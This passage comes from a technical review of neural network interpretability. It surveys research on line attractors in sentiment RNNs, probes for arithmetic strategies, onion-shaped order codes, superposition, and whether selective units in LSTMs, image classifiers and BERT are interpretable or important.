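To find out how, they searched for words that change the network's response to later words. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line into a two-dimensional plane, and while it is there, the words that follow have a different effect. After "not", for example, favourable words count as less favourable and unfavourable words as less unfavourable. The state then returns to the line, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words for the plane's two directions.

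The top two principal components did not capture this plane, presumably because the state is rarely far from the line. Keeping only the directions with the most variance can therefore discard part of the computation, as can picking out striking units.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also deleted the state's component in this plane at every step. The network could no longer handle context, but it still added up favourable and unfavourable words. The network's learned starting state also has a component in the plane, which gives extra weight to the first words of a review. Deleting only that component caused 68 more errors on the test reviews, while deleting the starting state's component in a random plane made no difference.

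They then built their explanation into a separate classifier that adds up word scores and lets modifiers change the scores of the next few words. It reached 95.63% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 93.57% for plain word counting and 95.84% for their best network, so it recovered about 90% of the network's advantage over word counting. On IMDB, where the best network was an LSTM, it recovered about 60%. Because the classifier learned its own scores, these results show that such a mechanism can reach this accuracy, but not that the network works the same way in detail.

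*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) extended the analysis to other labels. With three unrelated classes, the line becomes a triangle, because the network has to track how each class compares with the others. The study also points out that adding up evidence can't be enough for language modelling or translation. Most of the quotation, word-boundary and number units came from networks trained on those tasks, so the line attractor does not automatically provide an alternative explanation for them.

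### Two strategies for nested arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, studied networks that read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and output the answer. Their best GRU had only 15 units, so every unit could be inspected. Two changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, but one had almost no weight in the output. Another responded to minus signs and seemed to do other things as well. Hupkes and colleagues found these clues useful but could not draw firm conclusions from them, and noted that inspection misses anything spread over several units.

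They instead wrote down two procedures the network might be following. A recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and combines the results as brackets close. A cumulative procedure keeps one running total for the whole expression and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. Both give −1 for the expression above, but they pass through different values:

| Number just read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
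|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |

For each procedure, Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these values from all 15 units. They called such probes *diagnostic classifiers*. On expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones.

Testing two hypotheses on the same states is more informative than a single high score, because a probe powerful enough to compute the values itself should do well on both. However, the cumulative probe did poorly when the closing brackets all come at the end, as in (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). This case should be easy for the cumulative procedure, since no number follows a closing bracket and it never has to recall an earlier sign. The predicted totals also drifted with every symbol, whereas the procedure's total changes only at numbers.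 Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. They did not alter the states to check whether the network uses the total that the probe found.

### Many units for each word, many words for each unit

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that nearly every word changes nearly every unit, and that one unit can respond strongly to many different words. They measured a unit's *expected response* to a word as the average change in the unit's value when the network reads that word. Their tool, RNNVis, takes the large table of these responses, with a row for each word and a column for each unit, and *co-clusters* it, sorting words and units into matching groups at the same time.

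In an LSTM trained on news text, one group contained many prepositions and another contained modal verbs such as "would" and "could". Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. In a 50-unit GRU trained on Yelp reviews, an expert asked for two groups and got one with favourable words and one with unfavourable words. "Bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, which led the expert to find that the training data contained about three times as many positive reviews as negative ones. Retraining on balanced data raised test accuracy from 88.6% to 91.9%.

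The user chooses the number of groups, so getting two groups is not evidence that the network has two kinds of unit. A single line in the state space could produce the same picture. Suppose word $w$ moves the state a distance $v_w$ along the line, and the line's direction has the component $m_j$ for unit $j$. The expected response is then

$$s_j(w) = v_w \, m_j$$

Every word with some sentiment moves every unit that has a share in the line. Co-clustering would separate the units with positive $m_j$ from those with negative $m_j$, although both groups carry the same quantity. In the retrained GRU, units that responded negatively to "worst" always responded positively to "excellent", as this formula predicts. However, Ming and colleagues did not test for a line.

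Stepanik (2023) reported an apparently more extreme case in *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k thinking*. A 50-unit LSTM learned to predict the next move of a program playing rock-paper-scissors against people. At level 0 the program chose moves with fixed probabilities, at level 1 it played the best reply to a level-0 player, and at level 2 it played the best reply to a level-1 player. The LSTM predicted the program's non-random moves with 92% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

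After a few rounds, a classifier given all 50 activations identified the level in over 99% of test cases. When Stepanik joined two games so that the level changed halfway, the classifier soon identified the new level. He saw no unit that corresponded to the level and concluded that a combination of units holds the information. But he judged the units by eye and gave no score for the best one. Hahn and Baroni had also found no boundary units at first, because their cut-off was too strict. Stepanik trained a separate classifier for each round, so the level may be stored differently at different points in the game. He did not test whether the LSTM uses this information.

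### Order stored as size

Researchers who use a line attractor or a linear probe to explain a network assume that a quantity corresponds to some direction in the state space. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a representation that violates this assumption. The researchers trained GRUs of different sizes to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. In the smallest networks, a token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines the size of its contribution. Csordás and colleagues called this an *onion representation*, because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

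In a small example, token a adds to unit 1 and token b adds to unit 2. A token adds 1 in the first position, 0.4 in the second and 0.16 in the third, so the sequence "aba" gives the state (1.16, 0.4). Unit 1 is larger, so the network outputs a. It then takes that output as input and subtracts 1 from unit 1, which leaves (0.16, 0.4), so the next output is b. Subtracting 0.4 from unit 2 leaves (0.16, 0), so the last output is a.

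The final token can't be read directly from either unit. These are the values of unit 1 for all eight sequences:

| Sequence | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.56 |

When the sequences are ordered by unit 1's value, the last token alternates from one sequence to the next, so no threshold on unit 1 can identify it. Unit 2 is always 1.56 minus unit 1, so any weighted sum of the two puts the sequences in the same order or the reverse, and a threshold on the sum can't identify the last token either.

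Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by editing the state after the network had read a sequence. They counted a success when it then produced exactly the intended new sequence. One edit assumed that each position has its own set of directions, another that each pair of neighbouring tokens does. The onion edit subtracted the old token's direction and added the new one's, scaled for the position. The table gives success rates in percent:

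| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 94 |

The top row was a harder test than the onion edit because it changed about half of the tokens at once instead of one. But the pair edit also changed only one token, and it too failed in the two smallest networks. 64 units are too few to give each of 30 tokens a separate direction at each of nine positions, which may be why the network reuses 30 directions at different sizes.

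A linear probe and a small neural network also rarely recovered the whole sequence from the 64-unit networks, succeeding 1% and 4% of the time, while a probe that removed one layer at a time succeeded 97% of the time. These networks therefore represented information that the first two probes usually missed, which contradicts Hupkes and colleagues' suggestion that low probe accuracy means the information is not represented.

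In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on an LSTM that repeats English words sound by sound. A sound's contribution did shrink with position, but it also rotated, so that the same sound had almost unrelated directions at distant positions. Adding a steady rotation to the edit raised its success rate from 63% to 72% for invented target words and from 90% to 93% for real ones. Edits based on separate directions for each position succeeded at most 23% of the time. Momeni and colleagues studied a single network, and Csordás and colleagues found that the code depends on network size, so other LSTMs may store order differently.

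### The freedom to choose a description

Whole-state descriptions can show what networks have in common when their units differ. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. A claim about "unit 776" can't carry over to another network in this way, and even among the Italian agreement networks, some used one unit for both singular and plural and others did not.

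The method still depends on researchers' choices about how many dimensions to keep, how little a state must change to count as fixed, and which input to hold constant during the search. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which found fixed points in networks that classify users' requests, notes that changing inputs make such networks harder to analyse. A state that is fixed under zero input may not stay fixed while the network reads real words.

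Allowing non-linear codes gives researchers far more freedom. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any non-linear map. In one experiment, their maps passed an intervention test with 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

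This objection applies less to the onion and spiral codes because they follow short formulas. When Csordás and colleagues held two of the onion formula's scaling parameters constant instead of fitting them, the edit's success rate in the 64-unit network fell from 87% to 21%. The spiral formula outperformed the onion formula with fewer parameters, so extra flexibility can't explain its advantage. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the onion code among the counterexamples to the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction.

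Fixed-point analysis also applies to some current models. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes language models that refine their state by repeatedly applying the same block of layers, and cites evidence that the state settles at a fixed point for the vast majority of tokens. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, the eigenvalues that control memory are explicit parameters. Researchers can read them from the model instead of estimating them after training.

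### A line and a readable unit in the same network

A single unit can track a quantity even when the network represents that quantity along a line through the state space. When the state moves a distance $d$ along the line, unit $j$ changes by $m_j d$, and the squares of all the $m_j$ add up to 1. If 100 units share the line equally, each has $m_j = 0.1$ and none stands out. But one unit could have $m_j = 0.8$ while the other 99 have about 0.06 each. Colouring a text by that unit would show the quantity clearly, although the other units together would still carry a component of length 0.6.

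Such an arrangement could explain why a classifier can work without Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed other networks and did not report how much each unit contributed to the line's direction. That measurement would show whether a network with a sentiment line also has a sentiment unit.

Two descriptions fit Csordás and colleagues' largest GRU. Its gates shut sharply, at different positions for different units, so particular units hold the token from a particular position. The onion edit does not use this division, yet it succeeded 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues think it worked because the formula gives each unit its own rate of decay, so it can imitate gates that close one after another. A successful edit can thus support a description of the whole state even when a simpler description in terms of units is also correct.

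## Why a feature might or might not have its own unit

The largest of Csordás and colleagues' GRUs used different units for different positions in a sequence, while the smallest reused the same directions for every position. Networks trained on the same task can therefore differ in whether a *feature* (any property that a network represents) has its own unit. There are theoretical reasons to expect features to correspond to individual units, especially in an LSTM, but also reasons to expect that a unit will often respond to several features.

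### Reordering units and mixing them

Reordering the units of an LSTM doesn't change what it computes, provided the weights move with them. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what has to move: the weights and offsets that produce each unit's gates and candidate, and the weights through which its own layer and the next one read its hidden value. Flipping a unit's sign also leaves the computation unchanged if the sign is flipped in the weights and offset of the unit's candidate and in every weight that reads the unit. This is why the handwriting diagrams could show units with their signs flipped.

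Both changes keep each unit's value separate from the others. A rotation of the state space mixes the values and generally gives a different network. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) explains that a transformation of a plain recurrent network's state is harmless if it *commutes* with the activation function, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. For example, suppose the activation function is tanh, two units have values 1 and 0.5 before it is applied, and a rotation replaces the first value with their sum divided by √2. The first unit's value is then 0.87 if tanh is applied before the rotation, but 0.79 if it is applied after.

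For small values tanh is almost a straight line, so changing coordinates before or after applying it gives nearly the same result, and little in a plain network favours one set of coordinates over another. The gates in an LSTM favour particular coordinates more strongly.

### Two features in two cells

Suppose an LSTM has to remember whether it is inside a quotation and how far along the line it is. Let $q$ be 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside, and let $p$ rise from 0 to 1 along each line. The network could store each in its own cell, or it could store the mixtures

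$$a = \frac{q+p}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures contain the same information, since $q = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $p = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference appears when a quotation closes halfway along a line and the network has to erase $q$ but keep $p$:

| Storage | Memory before | Memory after | Forget gates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
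| Mixed | 1.06 and 0.35 | 0.35 and −0.35 | 0.33 and −1 |

A forget gate cannot be −1. Written out, the update that the mixed cells need is

$$a' = \tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b, \qquad b' = -\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

Each new value depends on the other cell's old value. In matrix form, these dependencies are off-diagonal terms. A forget gate has no such terms because it multiplies only its own cell's memory.

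The LSTM can get round this by keeping both forget gates at 1 and adding −0.71 to both cells, which removes the quotation state and preserves the line position. But this is exact only if $q$ was 1. If $q$ had decayed to 0.8, the same subtraction would leave it at −0.2, whereas closing the forget gate of a cell that held only the quotation state would clear it whatever its value.

The network could instead adjust how much it subtracts according to the stored value, because the candidate is computed partly from the hidden state. But the hidden state distorts that value. With the output gates open, $(\tanh a + \tanh b)/\sqrt{2}$ falls from 0.86 at the start of a line to 0.63 at the end, although $q$ is 1 throughout. A separate cell would give 0.76 at both. Mixing is therefore possible, but it is either less precise or needs other units to correct the errors.

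Mixing features across cells also stops being a disadvantage when the network stores and erases those features at the same times. If two cells always have equal forget gates, their memories shrink by the same factor, and so does any mixture of them. The gates therefore give separate cells an advantage only for features that the network has to store or erase at different times.

If this argument is right, single units should be easier to interpret in LSTMs than in plain recurrent networks. Hahn and Baroni's results on running text fit this prediction. The best single units in their LSTMs detected word endings much better than those in their plain networks, while the gap was far smaller for the full states. The two types of network also differ in other ways, including how well they retain information, so the gates may not fully explain the result.

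A network can also tolerate changes that are not exact symmetries. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, studied plain tanh networks, which do not allow arbitrary rotations. In a 72-unit network trained to repeat a sequence, removing one group of recurrent couplings left accuracy at 100%, while removing another lowered it to 64%. So a network that mixes features across units might work well enough on the data it receives, even if it isn't exactly equivalent to one with a separate unit for each feature. Dräger did not test LSTMs.

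### The contrast with a transformer

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer as having a *privileged basis* when something in its design makes individual coordinates special. An activation function applied to each unit does this, and so do an LSTM's gates.

A transformer's residual stream has no such feature. Each layer reads the stream through a table of weights and adds its result to it, so anyone who rotates the stream can rotate the weights to match. The same is true of the simplest model that Elhage and colleagues studied, which stores its input through a table $W$ and reads it back through $W^\top$. For any rotation $O$,

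$$(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top O^\top O W = W^\top W$$

The rotated model gives the same outputs, although every coordinate of its stored state has a different meaning. An LSTM's cell state is also a running sum, but it could be rotated in this way without changing the model's outputs only if all its gates were equal and nothing squashed the cell's output.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for single-concept units in the layer outputs of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The concepts were categories of hospital diagnosis. Most units were not selective, and the highest selectivity was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means a unit is associated with only one of the concepts. This is roughly what one would expect if the layer outputs had no privileged basis, but a better test would compare the units with randomly rotated coordinates.

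### Holding several items at once

Before Karpathy's coloured text appeared, psychologists had proposed another reason for specialised units, which is that a network may need them to hold several things at once. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once. The network developed units for single letters and words, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words. One of its 200 hidden units responded selectively to the word "cot".

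Their explanation is that distributed patterns can become ambiguous when a network adds them together. Suppose four words have these patterns over four units:

| Word | Pattern |
|---|---|
| cat | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| dog | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| sun | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| pen | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

If words share four units, "cat" and "dog" together can give the activations 1, 1, 1, 1, and so can "sun" and "pen". Psychologists call this ambiguity the *superposition catastrophe*. If each word has its own unit, every combination gives a different result.

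*Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) tested the explanation by changing only the training. The network had 200 hidden units and its task was to repeat words. Each word combined one of ten first consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants, so 1,000 words were possible. The network learned either 30 or 300 of these words, one at a time or in lists of up to nine.

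Selectivity was measured as a unit's lowest activation for any word containing a letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. The measure is strict, since one exception in 1,000 words can greatly lower the score.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units with selectivity of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
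| Lists | 30 | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | Almost as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Letter units appeared only with lists from the large vocabulary. Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on 30 words resolved ambiguous sums by guessing familiar words, which would explain why it failed on new ones. With 300 words there were too many possibilities for guessing to work. The pattern held in five repetitions, with an average of 12.4 letter units.

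The networks trained on lists also needed far more training, so Bowers and colleagues checked whether difficulty alone produces letter units. They made the single-word task harder by reducing the hidden layer to as few as ten units. The ten-unit network needed ten million trials and still developed no unit with a selectivity above 0.5.

The experiment shows convincingly that the task affects whether specialised units form, but the ambiguity argument does not fully explain why they should be *single* units. If three words have the patterns (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), every unit responds to two words, yet the three possible pairs add up to (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), so there is no ambiguity. Combinations can be told apart as long as no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, and 200 units are more than enough for 30 such letter patterns.

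The deciding factor may be that these units could not exceed 1. If each unit in the example stops at 1, all three pairs give (1, 1, 1), so they can't be told apart, while one unit per word still works. A network could avoid the limit by using smaller activations, so the limit too makes mixing harder but not impossible. In both this argument and the one about gates, single units have an advantage because the network applies some operation to each unit separately.

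Bowers and colleagues also removed the letter units one at a time. Removing a unit had almost no effect on words without its letter, but the network failed on an average of 25% of the words with it. The most selective units were not the most important. By their published figures, removing a unit with selectivity of at least 0.5 caused failures on 16% of the words with its letter, compared with 33% for less selective units. Removing one unit for the letter "i", with selectivity 0.42, made the network fail on every word containing an "i", while removing another with selectivity 0.99 had no effect. Removing the network's only unit for "x" caused no failures either.

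Selective units can also form in a network that does not have to hold several items. In *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, Bowers (2017) described a network without recurrence that learned to recognise people from one photograph at a time. Sixteen of its 500 hidden units each responded to a single person.

### More features than units

A network may have more features to represent than it has units, in which case not every feature can have its own unit. Elhage and colleagues use *superposition* to mean storing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

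In the smallest case, one unit stores two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as their difference, $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network then estimates $x_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$, where the *ReLU* function replaces negative values with zero.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Stored $h$ | Read as $x_1$ | Read as $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

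Sharing works perfectly until both features are active. Suppose each is active a fraction $r$ of the time, independently of the other, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The total squared error, averaged over all inputs, is then

$$\text{sharing: } \frac{r^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{storing one feature and guessing the other's average: } \frac{r}{3} - \frac{r^2}{4}$$

Sharing has the smaller error when $r$ is below 4/7. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the error from sharing is about 19 times smaller, but if both are always active, it is four times larger.

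How the network reads the unit also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that as the two features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all the variation in both, while a linear readout always misses at least half. A linear probe can therefore make such features look poorly represented even if the network recovers them well.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find these solutions. In one experiment, a small model had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. Activating one feature also gives its two neighbours a reading of 0.31 and the other two a reading of −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small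 negative offset can remove the readings of 0.31.

Elhage and colleagues varied how important and how rare a feature was, and found that the model either ignored it, stored it in superposition or gave it its own dimension. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt. The models also tended to keep features at right angles if they occurred together, and to let them interfere with each other if they rarely did.

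In these experiments, nothing initially tied a feature to a single unit. After ReLU was added to the stored values, many units represented exactly one feature. As features became rarer, more units represented several, and the same model could contain both kinds of unit. The published figure for each setting shows the best of 1,000 trained models, although typical models were often similar.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, suggest one way ReLU could produce this alignment. When all but one of a layer's units receive negative input, ReLU sets those units to zero, and the remaining unit alone represents the network's input. In an image network, they found that units that tended to be active together with the rest of the layer were less interpretable. A closed output gate silences an LSTM unit in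 a similar way, though nobody seems to have tested whether it has the same effect.

The toy models have no recurrence, and most only have to reproduce their input. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the toy-model work prompted efforts to recover overlapping features with dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders.

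### Polysemantic units without superposition

A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces such units, but a network can also have them without superposition. In the two-cell example, both mixed cells respond to quotations and to line position, although there are only two features and their directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features and how well a readout can recover them, rather than by what single units respond to.

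The reason a feature lacks its own unit affects what a researcher should do next. A linear map of the units can recover every feature exactly if the features are merely rotated, but not if there are more features than units.

A unit can also look polysemantic because the observer has described it incorrectly. Hahn and Baroni's German boundary unit seems to mix two features if we assume it detects the ends of words, but it represents only one if it tracks uncertainty about the next character.

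### Predictions and findings

The arguments favour separate units for different kinds of features:

| Argument | Likely to have its own unit | Likely to share units |
|---|---|---|
| Gates act on each unit | Features stored or erased at different times from others | Features stored and erased together |
| Sums can be ambiguous | Features that occur together in many combinations | Features that occur one at a time |
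| Space is limited | Important features that are often active | Rare features, especially ones that never occur together |

Quotation units fit every row of the table. Quotations start and end independently of line breaks, can coincide with almost any other feature of the text, and are common in a novel like *War and Peace*. We therefore can't use the discovery of quotation units to decide which argument is right.

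Karpathy's web-address unit could be a more informative case. Web addresses start and end independently of other features of the text, which favours a separate unit, but they take up little of the text, which favours a unit shared with other features. The coloured passages show that the unit is active inside web addresses, but not whether it also responds to something unrelated elsewhere. Listing its strongest activations over the whole test text would help to answer that.

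The gate argument might also explain why two kinds of network seemed to store sentiment differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' classifiers only had to keep a running total until the end of a review, so they never had to erase sentiment while keeping something else. They stored it along a line through the whole state. Radford and colleagues' network developed a sentiment unit. It had to predict every character, which requires retaining spelling, grammar and topic for different lengths of time. The comparison is only suggestive, because a single unit in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' classifiers might also have followed the line closely.

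In handwriting, the current direction of the pen changes at every step and doesn't need to be stored for long, so the gates give little reason to expect it to have its own unit. Many cells respond to direction, which is consistent with this, although an untrained network could have such cells too.

The clearest support for the argument about space comes from Csordás and colleagues, whose networks reused directions when they had few units.

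The arguments are less useful for predicting how many units a feature should have. Some of the Italian agreement networks used one unit for both singular and plural, while others used separate units, and the gates can preserve the subject's grammatical number in either arrangement. The arguments also don't rule out copies, because a network with spare units loses little by storing sentiment in one unit and again across many others.

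One could test the gate argument by training LSTMs in which groups of units share their gates. The network could then mix the memories within a group without making them harder to erase, so specialised units should become rarer as the groups grow. If specialised units remained just as common, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps the tanh that squashes each unit's output.

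## Tests of selective units in image classifiers and transformers

In 2018 researchers began to dispute openly whether explanations based on single units were reliable, mainly for networks that classify images. The critics included Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit in the work they questioned. Image classifiers suit tests of single units because every image has a known class, so researchers can score all the units with one formula and then remove them one at a time.

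### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied a small network that recognises handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for the thousand classes of ImageNet. The larger two are convolutional, which means that they apply the same filters all over the image, and a "unit" is the whole output of one filter. The researchers measured each unit's selectivity as

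$$\frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

They then set units to zero and measured how much worse the network became. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those units should have done the most harm. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others, and in the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428. Combining the layers could produce some of that negative correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while removals did more harm in early layers.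 The relationship was negative within individual early layers and absent within later ones.

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether networks that depend heavily on single directions generalise worse. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and removed units in random order. Accuracy fell sooner in these networks than in those trained on correct labels. They then trained 200 networks on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, varying the seed, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best kept their accuracy better as units were removed than the five that generalised worst.

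This second result has little to do with readable units. Memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once, so the difference seems to depend on how much of its capacity a network uses. The argument against interpreting selective units is based on the experiments that removed single units.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading", but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. These two measures can differ greatly. CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle and six of animal. A perfect vehicle detector, with activation 1 for every vehicle and 0 for every animal, has a class selectivity of 0.5, the same as a unit whose average activation is 3 for cats and 1 for every other class.

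### Harm to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks, which sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, had a unit that responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

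Such effects barely change overall accuracy because each class is a tiny part of the test. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the layer with the bed unit, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points. Removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy more in the worst-affected class.

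Reporting the worst of 365 classes can exaggerate an effect, just as reporting the best of 500 handwriting cells can. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit changed the outcome for a random 4% of images, half for the better and half for the worse, the worst class would lose about four points by chance, far less than 23 or 50.

To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer's coordinates at random and removed the new directions one at a time. The most affected classes lost less accuracy than when the researchers removed real units, so this layer's units are more specialised than arbitrary directions.

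How specialised units become depends on the training method. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the layer's units at each training step, the network developed far fewer interpretable units, and removing one reduced accuracy on any class much less. Overall accuracy was two points lower than without dropout.

A similar issue arose in the English agreement network. Removing the singular unit badly hurt performance on some sentence types but had no large effect on a mixed set of natural sentences. Average performance over many kinds of input is a poor test of a unit that matters for only one kind.

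### Training selectivity down and up

Removing a unit can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of the units. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. The table shows what happened when they discouraged selectivity, with Tiny ImageNet being a reduced version of ImageNet:

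| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (ordinary training) | 51.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 | No significant change from 51.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | A tenth of the ordinary level | About 1 point lower |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | A twentieth of the ordinary level | About 2 points lower |

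Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and at a strong setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they encouraged selectivity only in the last three layers, so the drop is not explained just by early layers needing features that many classes share, such as edges.

A network could also have stayed selective under the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective sums. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers.

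The experiment shows that networks can classify images well with little class selectivity. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, because the penalty produces a different network.

The evidence from language was also less clear than Leavitt and Morcos suggested. They cited Donnelly and Roegiest to show that ablating the sentiment unit had an uncertain effect, but that study removed the unit only from a classifier's input. They also cited *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), which found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

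### A BERT unit with three meanings

Text has no fixed list of classes, so researchers often describe a language model's unit by the passages that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether such descriptions hold for other texts. BERT, an early transformer from Google, places a special token at the start of each input. The researchers treated the 768 values at that token in the final layer as units.

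Researchers searched four collections of text for the sentences that most activated unit 221. The sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia gave the dates of historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Searching only one collection would have led to a clear but wrong description of the unit.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them:

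| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activations of a unit | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But random directions looked just as meaningful as units. Each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

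Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this to how sentences are arranged in BERT's state space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a common topic, whatever the direction represents.

They did find evidence of more stable meanings. They sorted the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. In a single collection, this would happen by chance for one in 60 unit-word pairs. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, whereas chance would give fewer than one in ten million if the collections were independent. This method uses a unit's full range of activations and several kinds of text, while Kementchedjhieva and Lopez described their word unit from its five strongest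 contexts in one collection.

### Units that encode a property and units that affect it

Probes can also mislead researchers who use them to choose units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking units in multilingual BERT. One used the weights of a linear probe, and another chose the units that most helped a probe designed for normally distributed activations. The third used no probe and ranked units by how much their average activation differed between categories such as singular and plural words.

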